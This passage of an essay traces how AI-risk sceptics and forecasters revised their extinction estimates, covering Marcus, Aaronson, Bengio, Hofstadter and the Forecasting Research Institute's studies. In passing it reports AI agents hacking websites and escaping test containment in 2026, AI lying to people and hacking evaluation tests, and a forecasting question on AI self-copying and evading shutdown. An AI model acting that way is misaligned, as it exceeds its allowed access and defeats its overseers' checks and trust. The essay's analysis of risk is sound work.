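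Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that help across a wide range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This is sensible for measures like better computer security, but it doesn't settle whether to restrict AI development, which would be justified at some levels of risk but not at others. They say that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. One reader commenting on the essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably.

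They also hint at where they stand. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist, which puts their limit at around 0.015%. This is a limit for using the label, not their own estimate, but setting one seems inconsistent with their refusal to take any of these numbers seriously.

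They explained at length why they wouldn't give a probability, and neither of them appears to have given one earlier and then withdrawn it. They kept to this position in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI will spread through the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They wrote that probabilities of AI risk lack a meaningful foundation, and called catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the dangers they discussed. They recommended making society better at absorbing harm. The essay came out before the incidents of 2026, so it can't show how they weigh those incidents.

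Narayanan and Kapoor had, however, said in 2024 what would change their view on policy. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The two wrote that if they accepted this at face value, they would want the safe transition to such machines to be a global priority. But the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams. They agreed with the 96% on that definition but thought it meant little for policy, because exam results can't even predict whether AI will replace workers.

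## Gary Marcus: up to 3% in 2025

Gary Marcus agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody can estimate the risk of extinction precisely, but he doesn't think this is a reason to leave the risk out of policy. In July 2025 he raised his own published estimate to about 3%, which makes him the clearest case of a sceptic who raised his estimate and explained why. Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, and founded an AI company that Uber bought in 2016. He has argued for years that language models are unreliable and far from human intelligence, so people often group him with LeCun and Pinker, but he has never been as sure as they are that AI won't kill everyone.

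### Doom and catastrophe

In early June 2023, days after the Statement on AI Risk, Marcus told the news agency AFP that the existential threats from AI might currently be "overblown", according to The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023). He was more worried that someone would use AI to manipulate the markets and cause chaos in America, that Americans would wrongly blame Russia, and that the quarrel would escalate into nuclear war. Briefly's article of the same title quotes another part of the interview, in which he said of the worst case, "Extinction? I don't know." LeCun called the same idea "preposterously ridiculous" that month.

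Marcus gave his reasons in the 2023 essay *p(doom)*. He took the term to mean the chance that humans go extinct soon, "say in the next hundred years", and said only that it was neither 0% nor 100%. He found it hard to construct a realistic scenario in which everyone dies, because people are resourceful and live all over the globe. He noted that Covid killed about one person in a thousand, and he doubted that even a nuclear war would reach every part of the Earth.

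But he didn't think his own failure to imagine a scenario proved much. Some people once couldn't imagine that heavy machines would fly, and hardly anyone in 1990 foresaw social networks with a billion users. He concluded that nobody had a sound argument that the chance was zero, or even tiny. That objection applies equally to Andreessen's estimate of zero and Booch's oxygen comparison.

Marcus then distinguished p(doom) from what he called p(catastrophe), the chance of an incident that kills at least 1% of the population. Of eight billion people, that is at least 80 million deaths, ten times his figure for Covid deaths. He thought this much more likely than extinction, because killing everyone is hard even for someone who is trying, whereas a war that starts by mistake could kill 1%.

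The two probabilities also rest on different assumptions. Researchers argue about the chance of doom given superintelligence, which nobody has built, but Marcus wanted them to think about the chance of catastrophe given widespread use of AI, which had already begun. He was more afraid of people giving mediocre AI jobs it couldn't do, such as running military strategy, than of a machine clever enough to catch its own errors. He also disagreed with people who thought GPT-4 had raised the odds of doom. His estimate therefore didn't depend much on how capable the latest model was, which helps explain what changed it later.

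Marcus argued that people who say nobody can estimate p(doom) confuse what we can know with what can hurt us. Nobody can put a good number on the danger from synthetic biology either, but we still take precautions. He quoted Aryeh Englander, a graduate student writing a dissertation on such estimates, as saying that p(doom) matters only for decisions, since people with a higher estimate will accept larger sacrifices to reduce the risk.

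### From "vanishingly unlikely" to "maybe 3%"

In May 2025 Marcus debated Liron Shapira. The show notes for Doom Debates' *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025) describe an argument over whether p(doom) is about 50%, as Shapira thinks, or less than 1%. Shapira wrote the notes, so "less than 1%" may be his summary of Marcus's position and not a number Marcus gave.

Marcus described the debate two months later in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*. He wrote that he had told Shapira the chance of literal extinction was low because humans are genetically and geographically diverse and remarkably resourceful. At the time, catastrophe seemed likely to him but outright doom seemed "vanishingly unlikely", partly because he thought AI itself was unlikely to be malicious any time soon. He considered the paperclip story contrived and had criticised the *AI 2027* scenario. He mainly feared people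 who would misuse AI, for example to make biological weapons at home, but he thought others would eventually stop them, perhaps after a great deal of damage.

Several days of news about Elon Musk and his company xAI followed. At the launch of xAI's model Grok 4 on 9 July, Musk said AI would most likely be good for humanity. But he said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, and would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Marcus found this terrifying coming from a man who had warned in 2014 that AI developers were "summoning the demon".

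Meanwhile, Grok was producing antisemitic text, praise for Hitler and material about sexual violence, and xAI struggled for days to stop it. The company traced one episode, in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler", to a few small changes in Grok's instructions. Marcus inferred that xAI was controlling its model by trial and error. Grok also sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before answering questions, including one about pizza. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who acknowledged that he worked for a competitor, complained that xAI had ignored other developers' safety practices. Marcus agreed that xAI had either skipped the usual checks before release or done them badly. While Marcus was drafting his post, the *Washington Post* reported that the US Defense Department had begun using Grok.

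None of this was evidence that AI had become much more capable. Marcus listed eleven things it might take to "really screw up the planet". Nine describe a person with global reach, devoted followers, influence over governments, an appetite for risk and at least a reckless indifference to humanity. He thought Musk fitted this description. The other two describe an AI that people have given enormous power and that its owner can't fully control. Marcus said the AI needn't be very smart.

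He also had a rough idea of how it might happen. Musk hoped to build tens of billions of robots, and a badly made AI running them worldwide could go "truly, horribly wrong". Language models might one day command drones or even nuclear weapons. The robots matter most because they bear on Marcus's main reason for thinking extinction unlikely. Billions of them could perhaps hunt down people in remote villages, which a chatbot can't do.

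Marcus put his p(doom) at "maybe 3% now, much higher than a month ago", which he believed was still lower than most people's in the industry. He kept most of his reasons for optimism. In his view, humans were as resourceful and widely scattered as before, and he was still betting on "Team Human". He gave Musk almost no chance of having a billion robots within the decade and not much more in the next one. He thought Grok was far from matching human intelligence and hardly smart enough to plan world domination, and that there was still time to prepare.

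The post's last sentence concerns a different danger, that a powerful person might accidentally release an AI that causes "significant harm to the world", a phrase Sam Altman had used at a 2023 Senate hearing where he and Marcus both testified. Significant harm falls far short of extinction, but the 3% can't be the chance of such harm, because Marcus had already considered catastrophe likely in May. It must refer to extinction or something close to it, which puts him above the 1% line for a near-zero estimate. He gave no deadline this time, but the most likely one is the hundred years he had in mind in 2023.

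### Was the rise too large?

Marcus never said what his estimate had been in June 2025, and the strength of the evidence he needed to reach 3% depends heavily on that starting point. One measure of strength is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the old odds of the claim by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. Marcus needed evidence with a Bayes factor of about 3 if he started at 1%, and about 31 if he started at 0.1%, which is a fair reading of "vanishingly unlikely".

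Tripling the estimate is fairly easy to defend. Within a few days, the owner of a leading AI company said that he could live with a bad outcome, the company failed to control what its model wrote, and the American military turned out to be using that model anyway. If AI is eventually going to kill everyone, there will probably be many weeks like that one beforehand. A safer world would have some too, but plausibly only a third as many. Marcus also wrote that the reckless person might be "Elon or otherwise", and that the United States had almost no regulation to stop such a person.

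Little of this was new, however. Musk's wealth, following and taste for risk had been public knowledge for years, and Marcus himself noted that Grok had been causing problems since 2023. He had also considered this route to extinction in the 2023 essay. There he quoted an education researcher's remark that, in a world with atomic bombs, one crazy leader would be enough to bring doom. He also listed "the deliberate commands of a madman" among the routes for which he couldn't think of a compelling scenario. Offensive text is also poor evidence that a system could kill anyone, let alone cause human extinction.

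A rough calculation shows what each starting point would imply. Suppose that nearly all the risk comes from the route Marcus described. Let R be "a powerful, reckless person hands wide control to an AI they can't manage" and K be "that AI kills everyone". Then:

P(doom) ≈ P(R) × P(K, given R)

The news gave Marcus a reason to raise P(R) but hardly any reason to raise the second term, since people were no easier to kill than in June. Because P(R) can't be more than 100%, an estimate of 3% requires the second term to be at least 3%. So if his p(doom) had been just under 1%, he must have given R a chance of no more than about one in three, which would have been reasonable. If it had been 0.1%, he must have given R no more than about one in thirty, which would have been surprisingly low for someone who had been writing about errant dictators and deranged leaders since 2023.

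The most likely explanation is that Marcus hadn't properly counted this route when he debated Shapira, and that the news led him to connect things he mostly knew already. He wrote that the danger "crystallized" for him over those few days. Correcting an oversight is a good reason to change an estimate. But in that case much of the increase corrected an estimate that had been too low, and he shouldn't expect similar bad news about xAI to triple the figure again.

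Someone who shares Marcus's confidence in human resilience could still find 3% too high. It requires at least a one-in-33 chance that the reckless owner's AI would kill everyone, and his only suggestion for how it could reach them all was a fleet of robots that he didn't expect for decades, if ever. Over a hundred years, 3% isn't absurd, but it would depend mostly on those robots.

The increase made little practical difference by Englander's test. In July 2025 Marcus called for legal liability, audits, malpractice standards and international treaties, but he had already wanted strong regulation of AI when he testified to the Senate two years earlier, when his p(doom) was much lower.

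### "No, Anderson Cooper"

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most prominent people warning of AI catastrophe, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The physicist Max Tegmark had called the book the most important of the decade, while the *New York Times* had likened it to Scientology. Marcus reviewed it for the *Times Literary Supplement*. In a short post introducing his review, *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, he wrote that the truth was somewhere in between and advised readers, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." He thought the book succeeded as a call to take AI risk seriously but was weak and unconvincing on how AI would wipe out humanity. Two months after raising his own estimate, he still rejected the argument of those with the highest estimates.

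On 8 September 2026, *OpenAI's Egregious Pattern of Misconduct* (Marcus, 2026) listed nine troubling reports about the company from a single week. OpenAI's agents had hacked a German website as well as Hugging Face, and Reuters had reported signs that the company knew about the German incident for weeks without disclosing it. Marcus thought the company had apparently covered it up. Like the evidence that had raised his estimate in 2025, the hacking involved poor control and a careless owner, but this time the owner was a different company and the agents had done more than write offensive text.

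Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same day. Marcus first responded in *Two dire warnings* (2026) that he disagreed with Coxon "around timing" and thought him wrong about what AI was likely to do anytime soon. But he found Coxon's account of how people think inside OpenAI and Anthropic disconcerting and plausible. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall, who doubts that anyone can put meaningful probabilities on extinction, took Marcus to mean that Coxon was too alarmist about the time horizon but not implausible.

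Marcus was harsher the next day, after Coxon had told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. He defended Coxon against false stories about his career and politics, but told readers not to worry about that scenario. He wrote that AI was already causing harm, and that constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made the situation worse. Marcus doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon", and says they aren't superintelligent yet, though they presumably will be eventually. He argues that even a superintelligence that wanted power would have to kill every last person. He has never seen a doomer explain convincingly how it would do that, and he thinks doomers know nothing about how wars work.

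It is reasonable to ask for such an explanation from someone who expects extinction within five years. The demand is less persuasive over a longer period because, as Marcus himself warned in 2023, arguments from a lack of imagination have a poor record. He also complains that every warning of doom brings the AI companies billions more from investors. If so, the warnings may do harm, but they could still be accurate.

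Marcus's post telling Cooper not to worry about 2030 is consistent with a 3% risk over a century, because it concerns a much shorter period. Spread evenly over the century, a 3% risk would amount to only about 0.12% by the end of 2030. Marcus would presumably put the risk by then even lower, because he expects superintelligence and large numbers of robots to come later.

No newer estimate from Marcus has turned up in his posts or in news coverage up to early December 2026, so we can't tell whether he would still choose 3%. He probably hasn't gone back to "vanishingly unlikely", because in October he still had the worry that led him to 3%. Early that month, Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", meaning a species whose role is to start up its digital successor. Marcus replied that it was terrifying to see the world's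 richest man ready to replace humans with machines (Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*).

One of his reasons for keeping the figure low has also become less secure. In 2025 he could point out that Grok was a long way from human-level intelligence. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large batch of new mathematical results. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system behind them might be a real step towards human-level intelligence, or might be a clever method that works only where a computer can check the answers. He complained that OpenAI had published too little to tell which. But he knew from the break-ins he had listed a month before that OpenAI's systems had become good at more than mathematics.

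## Aaronson, Bengio and Hofstadter: scientists who grew more worried

Marcus raised his estimate to 3% but still argues with people who expect doom, so he remains known as a sceptic. People who move further than he did usually lose that label, which distorts any study of those now known as critics. Suppose that forty well-known scientists dismissed the extinction risk in 2018 and that ten of them now fear it. Someone who looks for prominent critics in 2026 will find the other thirty and conclude that nobody has changed their mind, whereas following the original forty would show that a quarter had. LeCun, Andreessen and Pinker are easy to find today partly because they still hold the views that made them known as critics.

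Yoshua Bengio would have been on the 2018 list, and LeCun cited him to Scott Aaronson as a fellow sceptic. Since 2023 Bengio has been one of the best-known people warning about AI catastrophe, and few readers now think of him as a former sceptic. Published lists of p(doom) values obscure such changes because they mostly give each person's latest figure. One widely used list has Aaronson at 5–50% but omits his 2023 figure of 2%. It also leaves out Douglas Hofstadter, who changed his mind very publicly but never gave a number.

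Others may have changed their views without ever having been listed as prominent critics. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) says that until recently he was more anxious about climate change than about AI. He has now joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be.

Choosing people to study because they changed their minds creates the opposite bias, so we can't use Aaronson, Bengio and Hofstadter to estimate how common such changes are. But we can learn what kind of evidence persuaded them and consider whether it should also persuade the critics who haven't changed their views.

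### What Aaronson's 2% meant

Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, used to think the danger was remote. In a 2025 post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he recalled that around 2008 he, like most of his colleagues, had found such worries "comically premature". In a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, he said that for all he knew human-level AI was thousands of years away. He gave a milder account on the AI safety podcast AXRP in April 2023, saying he had neither wholeheartedly endorsed the idea of existential risk from AI nor dismissed it. On either account, he didn't think the problem was urgent, but he didn't say the risk was zero.

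Aaronson's 2% figure first appeared early in 2023, when he wrote that he might accept a risk of existential catastrophe as high as 2% in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers mistook this for a forecast, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked him why it was so low. That March, Aaronson replied in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that his probability depended heavily on how the question was worded. He gave about a 2% chance that the generative AI race would play "a central causal role" in human extinction, and a similar or perhaps higher chance that it would play such a role in saving humanity. Even before AI, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century far above 2%.

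He had two main reasons for not giving a higher estimate. He found it entirely plausible that AI would remain a set of tools, no more able to plot against people than Windows 11. He also doubted the orthogonality thesis, the idea that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In his experience, education improves people's goals as well as their abilities, so he thought it would take some effort to produce a machine that had mastered moral philosophy but cared only about paperclips. That experience is a reason to doubt the thesis, but human students start out with some sympathy for other people, and a machine might have none for education to build on.

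By December 2023 he was describing the 2% differently. Aaronson joked in *On being wrong about AI* that he had reached it by taking the geometric mean of the 50% his friends in the AI risk community would consider sane and the 0.1% his other friends might accept:

√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022

The sum is correct, and the joke is a good reason not to take the number too seriously. But he also said that the 2% was for the "classic" scenario of a machine like the paperclip maximiser. He gave a "much higher" probability to existential catastrophes in which AI was causally involved in any way. The event he had described in March was broader than the paperclip scenario, since an AI race could play a central part in starting a nuclear war without any such machine. His estimate therefore stayed at 2% over nine months while the event it covered became narrower.

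Other people disagreed about which side Aaronson was on, so a researcher collecting critics could have included him or left him out, depending on the source. In a list that the SSC Podcast carried in March 2023, Scott Alexander placed him among the people who were concerned, though with the lowest figure. Another podcast billed him as "Against AI Doomerism", but he called his real view more complicated in *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*.

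### How much of the rise to 5–50% is greater worry?

Aaronson gave his new range in an October 2026 interview. He said it depended "on the definition of doom" and included "all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves" in which AI plays a "causal role".

His 2% and 50% are almost certainly answers to different questions. If they were answers to the same one, he would have needed evidence with a Bayes factor of about 49 to move from 2% to 50%. The 50% presumably goes with a broad definition, for which he already had a "much higher" probability in 2023. If that meant 30%, say, a Bayes factor of 2.3 would have been enough to take him to 50%. For the paperclip scenario, a rise from 2% to 5% would need a factor of about 2.6. But even the 5% may cover more than that scenario, in which case his estimate for it may not have risen at all. His numbers are therefore consistent with a moderate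 increase on each definition, or with no increase.

Aaronson's writing is better evidence that he has become more worried. In 2023 he favoured continuing AI research with extreme caution. In his 2025 post he wrote that AI had begun to lie to people in pursuit of a goal and to hack the tests used to evaluate it, as Yudkowsky had warned, and that companies were abandoning safety commitments as they raced each other. He concluded that governments needed to be more cautious and that, since he had failed to foresee all this, "the least I can do is update". He was still much less confident of doom than Yudkowsky and Soares, and still had doubts about orthogonality and about whether a machine could cover the Earth in self-replicating nanotechnology within days. In *Archive for March, 2026*, Aaronson (2026) reviewed a documentary that likened the present to the early nuclear age, and said he would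 have a hard time improving on its message.

He went furthest on 15 September 2026, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026). He recalled that twenty years earlier, sceptical computer scientists used to say that a superintelligence wouldn't appear without warning, and that the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment to pursue strange goals and AI solved famous mathematical problems. He now thinks that time has come. He wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation and that he himself had been wrong. This counts as a revision even without a number, because he openly says he takes the danger more seriously.

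It's harder to say how much more likely he thinks extinction is. The mathematical proofs show that AI has become extremely capable, but they are little evidence of whether it would turn on people. The escapes are more relevant, but in an August post in *Archive for the 'The Fate of Humanity' Category* (Aaronson, 2026), Aaronson had pointed out that the agents were "merely" trying to cheat on tests and had no strange goals of their own. By his own account, the most alarming part of the old sceptics' test had not yet been met. In the same post he doubted that this was "literally our last year alive".

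Much of his distress is about losses that could happen without anyone dying. He doesn't know what his children should learn or what careers his students can expect, and he fears that mathematics may cease to be a human pursuit.

Politics may also have affected the upper end of Aaronson's range. In June 2026 he called the outlook for the world arguably the worst of his lifetime, in a post mostly about Donald Trump's dealings with Iran and the American government's treatment of Anthropic. If his broad definition includes a war that AI helps cause, he could raise his estimate because he trusts governments less, without changing his mind about AI.

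Aaronson seems to have become considerably more worried, but most of the apparent jump from 2% to 50% probably comes from the wider definition. He gives much more exact estimates when the question is well defined. On 24 November, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve, at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after AI refuted a related conjecture, then raised it after a new AI proof. He gave no such estimate for the future of humanity, writing only that he would pray for a good world at the bottom of "this terrifying rollercoaster".

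### Bengio: from science fiction to 20%

Bengio's clearest early dismissal is in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews by Martin Ford. He told Ford that it was fine for some people to study existential risk from AI, but that the scenarios were unrealistic given how researchers built AI. He said he regarded them as science fiction, a phrase LeCun and Ng were still using in the autumn of 2026. But Bengio added that things might be different in a few decades.

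Bengio changed his mind over the winter after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. A few days later he wrote in a blog post, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, that he probably wouldn't have signed such a letter a year earlier. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it might take five to twenty years.

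The shorter timeline made the problem seem urgent to Bengio, and he explained why he thought it was dangerous in another post, *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, in May 2023. The post starts from the premise that the brain is a biological machine, so people should in principle be able to build an equally intelligent machine. Such a machine would soon overtake people, because computers can take in far more data and share what they learn directly with one another. It could then become dangerous if someone gave it a destructive goal, or if it pursued a harmless-sounding goal in a harmful way. Bengio had read about the second problem before, including in Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), but he now took it seriously and concluded that nobody knew how to make a superhuman AI controllable.

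Bengio tried to explain why this had taken him so long in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published on his blog that August. He wrote that researchers, including himself, find it painful to think their own work might contribute to something terribly destructive, so they tend to brush the thought aside or look for comforting arguments. This is believable, and he had more reason than most to resist the idea because he had spent his career on neural networks. But it explains only why someone might dismiss a good argument. Researchers also dismiss bad arguments, and Bengio's discomfort in 2018 doesn't show whether the argument he resisted was good or bad.

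In July 2023 he gave the Australian broadcaster ABC a figure of "around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". He built it from several inputs. One was a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade. Another was a chance of more than 50% that AI itself, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying just these two gives:

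0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The second input is more than 50%, so the product is more than 25%. To reach about 20%, he must have allowed at least a one-in-five chance that such an attack would fail to cause a catastrophe, or made some similar adjustment. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that AI reaches human level after 2033, and including it would raise the total.

Bengio's 20% was for a catastrophe and included deliberate misuse, so it isn't directly comparable with an estimate of extinction. If one such catastrophe in ten killed everyone, the chance of extinction would be 2%, the same as Aaronson's figure that year. Bengio's estimate is rough, and changing either input would change it a good deal. Still, readers can see which step they disagree with, as they can with Ng's calculation. Bengio's and Ng's estimates differ mostly because of Ng's first step, an AI adopting a goal that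 involves wiping out humanity, and because Bengio included human attackers.

Bengio doesn't appear to have published a new percentage since then, but his view has continued to change. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. He told *Fortune* in January 2026 that he had become much more optimistic over the previous year because he thought this approach could work. Scientists who start to worry about AI can therefore become less worried later, as Bengio did, at least about the prospects for a technical solution.

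### Hofstadter: a collapse without a number

Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, became famous for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how minds might arise from mechanical parts. He thought machine intelligence was possible but very far off. In the book he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

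Hofstadter was still unimpressed by language models in June 2022. In *The Economist*, he described asking GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge had been carried across Egypt for the second time. It answered that this had happened in October 2016. He called its replies "cluelessly clueless", meaning that the model had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. His objection was much like Pinker's and Marcus's at the time.

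A year later he told the game designer Amy Jo Kim, in a podcast interview released at the end of June 2023, that it was traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had watched computers master chess, then Go, then translation, and now they could answer difficult questions in ordinary language. He had always assumed this was too far off to worry about. He was also astonished that a network in which signals travel in only one direction could produce anything like thought, because his own theory of the mind depended on loops. (A chatbot does have a loop of a kind, since it processes each word it has written before producing the next.) He now expected AI to overtake people soon, and said the thought depressed him every day.

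This counts as a revision under the definition used for the critics, because he openly said that a danger he used to think remote had become a real one. But his statements show only the direction of the change. Asked about AI destroying humanity, he said it wasn't clear that this would happen but that it was "certainly conceivable", which someone could say whether they thought the chance was 1% or 50%.

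He also feared that people might survive but become insignificant beside machines they could understand no better than a cockroach understands us. Part of that fear long predated ChatGPT. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, his former student, opens her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) with a 2014 meeting at Google where he said he was terrified that creativity and emotional depth would turn out to be easy to mechanise. By 2023 he thought this was happening within his lifetime, and he had also come to fear that AI might destroy us. Mitchell argued against the existential threat in the Munk Debate that same month.

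### Would the same evidence move LeCun or Andreessen?

All three scientists were surprised by how quickly AI improved. Fast progress weakens a low estimate that rests on AI being far away, as Bengio's and Hofstadter's did. It matters less for LeCun's, since in June 2023 he expected human-level AI in five to twenty years, the same range as Bengio. Andreessen's argument that code can't want anything doesn't depend on a date. So neither LeCun nor Andreessen was simply ignoring the news that shook Hofstadter.

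LeCun expects engineers to build guardrails that keep AI under control, but Bengio concluded that nobody knows how. He reached this conclusion by going back to arguments he had known for years and finding that he had no good answer to them, not from a new experiment that LeCun had missed. LeCun knows the same arguments and thinks he can answer them. Bengio's change gives an outsider some reason to doubt the guardrails, since he is as well placed as LeCun to judge and had good reason to want them to work. His more hopeful view in 2026 partly supports LeCun's belief that a safer design is possible, but Bengio treats finding one as a research problem that people still have to solve before it's safe to build the most powerful systems.

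Aaronson once compared AI to Windows 11, much as Andreessen compared it to a toaster. But Aaronson offered his comparison as one plausible future, while Andreessen presented his as a fact about what AI is. When agents began breaking into other companies' computers, Aaronson could treat this as a sign that he might be in a different future, a possibility that Andreessen's premise rules out.

The sceptics Aaronson remembers from 2006 are closer to LeCun. They expected AI to become dangerous gradually, with plenty of warning, and they said in advance what the warnings would be. LeCun also expects gradual progress, but he blames poor security for AI agents escaping from their tests in 2026. If his reassurance depends on people seeing the danger coming, he needs to say what it would look like. His colleagues used to list such escapes among the warnings.

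## Sceptical forecasters whose estimates were recorded twice

Reporters seldom ask LeCun or Andreessen the same question twice in the same words. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict the future, has recorded the estimates of less famous sceptics before and after weeks of argument, and has asked them what would change their minds. Many of these sceptics are superforecasters, people who have forecast accurately in tournaments on questions that resolve within a few years. FRI quotes them anonymously, so they can change their minds without embarrassment.

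### The 2022 tournament

FRI held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, answered questions about threats including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. FRI offered incentives for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts, but a prize for accuracy gives no incentive on extinction questions because nobody would be alive to collect it.

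By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. The institute counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. The superforecasters' median is near zero, but far higher than LeCun's asteroid comparison implies.

The superforecasters expected almost none of this risk to come soon. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives their estimate for extinction by 2030 as 0.0001%. If they had spread their 0.38% evenly over the rest of the century, they would have put about 0.04% before 2030, some 400 times as much. Humanity's survival to 2030 would therefore be little help in deciding who was right.

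These forecasters also gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 4% chance of a nuclear one. They thought an AI catastrophe was about half as likely as a nuclear one, whereas LeCun has said that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Individual estimates varied widely. Seven participants put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero, as Andreessen does, while one in twenty of the others put it at 37% or more. About 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts' median of 3% may partly reflect who agreed to take part.

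Wording can greatly affect estimates this small. In a separate FRI survey, members of the public gave a median extinction risk of 5% with one form of the question and one in 15 million with another. Superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities, so their answers would probably vary less with wording, but it would still be unwise to read much into the difference between 0.38% and, say, 0.2%.

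Experts and superforecasters barely changed their estimates after months of discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years but still disagreed about the risk of extinction.

### Eight weeks of argument

Scott Alexander suggested that the tournament was a poor test of persuasion. He thought many participants had hardly come across the arguments about AI extinction before, and they had a dozen other subjects to discuss. FRI also ran a study on AI alone in April and May 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

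FRI recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. It found the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and through the wider effective altruism movement. For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

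The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that for at least a million years the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below a million. This demanding definition excludes an outcome in which AI takes all power away from people but leaves them numerous and prosperous.

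The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each median moved towards the other by a fifth of its starting value, but the concerned group's was still about 170 times the sceptics', down from 250 times. With 11 people in a group, the median is the sixth-highest answer, so one person's change of mind could account for the sceptics' rise. Three of the six concerned members who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay attention to the risk after GPT-4, so the sceptics' arguments do not explain all of that group's fall.

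Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap well either, because each side could summarise the other's arguments accurately. So Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes, questions with answers due mostly by 2030 that would change people's estimates for 2100. They give an example of what a fairly strong crux would look like for a sceptic who starts at 1%. The sceptic gives some event a 20% chance of happening, and would raise the estimate to 3.37% if it happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't:

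0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

The sceptic's estimates after each of the two possible answers must average out to the present estimate, or the sceptic should have changed it already. The researchers found a question about as informative as this one for at least half the people in each group. Even after the more worrying answer, the estimate of the sceptic in the example would be in the low single digits.

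One of the best cruxes for the two groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. Such a finding would worry the sceptics more, and the concerned group would be reassured if the years passed without one. But the researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

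Apart from that question, different findings would change the two groups' estimates. The concerned group mostly wanted to know how alignment research would turn out. The sceptics' strongest cruxes were the development of lethal technologies and AI actually seeking power in harmful ways. They didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive, but said that real demonstrations of the dangers those arguments predict would change their estimates. Economic growth and most kinds of progress in AI's abilities were weak cruxes for both groups.

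By this standard, the Hugging Face break-in should interest the sceptics more than a mathematical proof. It doesn't settle the METR question, because an AI that escapes from a test hasn't necessarily copied itself or resisted shutdown. No ruling on that question was found. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, most of the study's questions don't resolve until 2030.

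The participants also thought it would be highly informative to see whether people on their own side changed their minds by 2030. The researchers think this is mainly because participants trust those people's reasoning, so a change of mind would suggest that surprising new information had emerged. This is sensible for any one person, but if every sceptic waits for the others to move first, the group could keep its estimate for longer than the evidence justifies.

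### Why the gap remained

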